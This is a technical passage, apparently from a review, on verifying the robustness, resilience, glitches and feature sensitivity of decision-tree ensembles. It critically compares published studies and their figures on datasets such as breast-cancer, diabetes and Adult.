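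Robustness figures are less precise when they come from fewer inputs. If the true robust share is 80%, a random sample of 50 inputs gives a figure within about 11 points of it in 95% of cases. For 500 inputs, the margin is about 3.5 points. Wine has only about 36 test rows, so a two-point difference there amounts to less than one row. Repeating the training in the July study did not reduce this sampling error, because the study used the same test rows each time. Chen and colleagues state that they averaged over 500 inputs, but the test sets for breast-cancer and diabetes contain only 137 and 154 rows. Those averages must therefore repeat rows, include training rows, or cover fewer inputs than stated.

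**Model size.** Chen and colleagues' two breast-cancer models both have four trees, but the robust one has a maximum depth of 8 and the ordinary one a maximum depth of 6. The July study tuned the size separately for each method. Both comparisons therefore mix the effect of the training method with that of model size.

The 32-bit rounding described earlier usually affects only a few borderline inputs, but it can affect many at once if a column holds whole numbers. Suppose a column runs from 0 to 10, is scaled to 0 to 1, and the ensemble splits it at 0.55. At ε = 0.05, every row with the value 5 can be moved exactly to the threshold, and rounding determines whether it crosses, with the same result for all of these rows.

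Some figures conflict even though they come from the same set of published models. The ordinary webspam model has a mean r* of 0.00076, so at most 19% of the inputs can be robust at 0.004, and at least 81% should show violations. Chandra and colleagues sampled 9,900 inputs for that model at 0.004 and found 125 violations, about 1%. They may have scaled the features differently, but the published numbers are not enough to determine the cause.

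### What ε means in a given column

A single ε can be too small to matter in one column and unrealistically large in another. In the Adult data, ages run from 17 to 90. When each column is scaled to run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.0033 is about three months, which cannot change an age recorded in whole years. Weekly working hours run from 1 to 99, so the same ε is about 20 minutes, also too small to change a value recorded in whole hours. Capital gains run up to 99,999, so it is about 330 dollars.

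The July study also encoded categories as consecutive numbers, and its ε is too small to turn one category into another. The verified accuracy of 85% therefore mainly covers small changes in the few columns with large numbers, and almost no real change in age, hours, occupation or marital status. A larger ε would not solve the problem, because a category could then change only to those with neighbouring numbers.

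The non-integer counterexamples described earlier, such as an age of 38.9, cause the opposite problem. They lower the robust share even though no such record can occur. A reader can detect both problems by multiplying ε by each column's range and checking whether a change of that size could happen.

### Resilience: robustness around the test points

Verified accuracy covers the regions around the test rows, but future applicants will not be the people in the test set. Calzavara and colleagues call a prediction resilient if it is robust at the test point and the model is also stable at every point in a neighbourhood around that point.

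In the running example, the prediction for (0.5, 0.5) is robust against changes of 0.05. The prediction for its neighbour (0.46, 0.54) is not, because an attacker can move that point to (0.45, 0.59), which scores +0.2. The prediction for (0.5, 0.5) is therefore not resilient for a neighbourhood of 0.04.

Existing robustness verifiers can prove resilience against the usual L-infinity attacker, although Calzavara and colleagues write that they cannot readily do so. If the model is stable at every neighbour, its prediction is the same throughout the neighbourhood and for a further ε in every direction. Resilience with a neighbourhood of radius h is therefore the same as robustness at ε + h. In the example, where ε = 0.05 and r* = 0.08, the prediction is resilient for a neighbourhood of radius 0.02, since 0.05 + 0.02 is below r*, but not for one of radius 0.04, since 0.05 + 0.04 exceeds it.

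In the experiments, the attacker can change any one feature by up to ε. A similar argument gives one box per feature, in which that feature varies by up to ε + h and all others by up to h. A box verifier such as VoTE can decide resilience with one call per feature, which is eight calls for a row of the diabetes data.

Their own method instead looks for all unstable regions of the input space, without using test data. For each tree, it finds the inputs that an attacker can push from a leaf of one class to a leaf of another. With ε = 0.05, tree 1 of the running example is unstable in the strip around its threshold of 0.45, where x1 is above 0.40 and at most 0.50. The method then checks whether the whole ensemble can change its prediction in each strip, and splits the strip if the answer is unclear. Below x2 = 0.58, moving x1 across 0.45 switches the score between −0.5 and −2.5, so the class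 stays the same. Above 0.58, the score switches between +0.2 and −1.8, so that part of the strip is unstable.

The analysis runs once per model and then applies to any input. A system could also use the result to withhold predictions for inputs in regions that the analysis has not proved stable.

### Robust training can raise robustness and lower resilience

Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary trees with scikit-learn and robust ones with TREANT. On breast-cancer, the attacker could change one feature by 0.15, and the neighbourhood radius was 0.05:

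| Model | Robust, ordinary | Robust, TREANT | Resilient, ordinary | Resilient, TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tree, depth 3 | 90.4% | 94.1% | 87.4% | 85.9% |
| 1 tree, depth 5 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 87.4% | 79.3% |
| 1 tree, depth 7 | 90.4% | 94.1% | 86.7% | 79.3% |
| 5 trees, depth 3 | 92.6% | 94.8% | 86.7% to 90.4% | 88.1% to 88.9% |
| 7 trees, depth 3 | 92.6% | 95.6% | 88.1% to 92.6% | 87.4% to 88.9% |
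| 9 trees, depth 3 | 94.1% | 95.6% | 88.9% to 93.3% | 86.7% to 88.9% |

The lower end of each interval comes from the analysis. The upper end comes from testing the model on 100 copies of the test set, with each row replaced by a random neighbour. A row is not resilient if the model failed on any of these neighbours. For single trees the two ends are equal, so those figures are exact.

TREANT had a higher robust share in every row of the table, but a lower resilient share for single trees. Its forest of nine trees was at best as resilient as the ordinary one. For five and seven trees, the intervals overlap, so they do not show which forest is more resilient.

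A likely cause is that robust training moves thresholds just out of reach of the training rows, where a slightly stronger attack can still cross them. The practical importance is less clear, because the features of this dataset are whole grades from 1 to 10. Adjacent grades are 0.11 apart after scaling, so no other grade lies within 0.05 of a given one. The neighbours that lower the resilient share include fractional grades, which no record contains.

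On diabetes and cod-rna, TREANT improved the lower bound on the resilient share for every model size. It also improved the robust share for every size except the single diabetes tree of depth 5, where both versions were robust on 63.6% of the rows. On cod-rna, an ordinary tree of depth 5 was accurate on 87.4% of the rows and robust on 43.3%, but resilient on only about 33%, which shows the effect of a small neighbourhood on a fragile model.

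The robust share varied between the 100 copies of a test set. For an ordinary seven-tree forest on diabetes, with neighbours up to 0.04 away, it ranged from 63.0% to 70.1%. This variation is no larger than expected from drawing another random sample of 154 rows. It mainly shows that a robust share from a small test set needs a margin of error.

The whole-space analysis is practical only for small ensembles. On diabetes models with trees of depth 3, it took seconds for 9 trees and about 16 minutes for 17 trees, using 20 threads. Stopping it early still gives valid lower bounds. For L-infinity attackers, rerunning an ordinary verifier at a few larger radii gives the same information about the test rows and works for much larger models.

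### Glitches

Because many robustness violations do not come from a flaw in the model, as the first section showed, Chandra and colleagues look for a more specific pattern, which they call a glitch. A glitch occurs when one feature rises, all others stay fixed, and the model's output moves sharply in one direction and then back within a short distance. For example, a lender might accept an applicant with a grade of 8.6, reject one with 8.65 and accept one with 8.7.

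The running example contains a glitch. At x2 = 0.6, the score is +0.2 for x1 = 0.45, −1.8 for x1 = 0.5 and +0.2 again for x1 = 0.56. The magnitude of a glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points. The outer points here can be just over 0.10 apart, so the magnitude is 2.0 / 0.10 = 20.

A single tree that splits twice on the same feature can produce a glitch, so Chandra and colleagues are not quite right that a glitch requires thresholds from two different trees. Large-spread training, which keeps the thresholds of different trees apart, therefore does not rule out glitches.

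Their tool, Vikriti, searches the whole input space with an integer program that contains three copies of the model, one for each point of the glitch. The problem is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The tool found glitches in all 15 models tested, including Chen and colleagues' robustly trained ones. Robust training reduced the number of affected features from three of eight to one on breast-cancer and from eight to six on diabetes. On ijcnn1, where robust training had also barely raised r*, 12 of the 22 features had glitches with or without it.

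The search scales fairly well on one feature at a time. For an ordinary model with 1,000 trees of depth 4, it took 216 seconds per feature on average and timed out on two of 357 features. For the robust model with 1,000 trees of depth 5, it averaged 2,195 seconds, and 21 features timed out at 5,000 seconds. Finding the largest glitch in any feature is harder, and the search finished for 10 of the 15 models. Z3 timed out on every feature of 10 models.

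A whole-space search can also find glitches where no data exist. In one breast-cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy fell from 0.80 to 0.29 and rose again to 0.71 as one measurement of cell shape increased from 0.0507 to 0.0539. Three oncologists confirmed that this behaviour is anomalous. But in the published record the standard error of the radius is fixed at −0.6, and a standard error cannot be negative. The glitch shows a defect in the model's function, but no patient could have that exact record. Limiting each feature to its possible values, which the integer program allows, would exclude such records.

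### Sensitivity over the whole input space

A model is sensitive to selected features, such as sex or age, if some pair of inputs that differ only in those features receives sufficiently different outputs. On the Adult data, Devos and colleagues asked this kind of question about two people who differ only in sex. The check uses no test set, so a proof that no such pair exists covers every possible applicant.

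*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (ICLR 2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard and uses a solver for constraints over yes-or-no variables to search for a sensitive pair. The later integer program by Varshney and colleagues handles ensembles of up to 800 trees. Either method can show that a sensitive pair exists, but finding one doesn't show how common such pairs are. Requiring that none exist may also be too strict, since Calzavara and colleagues argue that stability over the whole input space essentially forces a model to ignore the features that can change.

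Naik and colleagues address the first problem by counting regions, their term for the cells into which the thresholds divide the input space. A region is sensitive if crossing a limited number of thresholds on the selected features changes the score by more than a set gap.

The running example has six regions. Crossing one threshold on x1 changes the score by 2.0 everywhere, so with a gap of 1.5 all six regions are sensitive to x1, but the class changes only in the three regions with x2 above 0.58. Crossing the threshold on x2 changes the score by 0.7, so no region is sensitive to x2 at this gap. The choice of gap therefore matters as much for sensitivity as the choice of ε does for robustness.

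XCount takes each pair of allowed settings for the selected features, prunes the trees to match and counts the regions where the two scores differ enough. The same region can appear for several pairs, so XCount estimates the size of the combined set by random sampling. In the experiments, the estimate was guaranteed to be within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability.

Counting pairs is much harder than finding one. Naik and colleagues tested 3,194 problems on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, limiting each problem to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. XCount solved 1,552 of them, compared with 721 for the best general-purpose counting tool. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems on ensembles with more than 400 distinct thresholds, which a practical boosted model can easily exceed.

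Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could allow sensitivity on at most 1% of the input space. Counting sensitive regions does not measure this share directly, because a tiny region counts as much as a large one. Most regions also contain no records, since eight features with 40 thresholds each produce about 8 × 10¹² regions. A model could be sensitive in 0.1% of regions and still treat a large share of real applicants inconsistently, if they fall in those regions.

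The number of sensitive regions is more useful for comparing models. On the Adult data, Naik and colleagues trained boosted models of 20 to 40 trees with increasing L1 regularisation, a penalty that discourages unnecessary splits. They combined the thresholds of all the models so that the regions were the same for each one. Stronger regularisation reduced the number of sensitive regions, with almost no effect on predictive performance.
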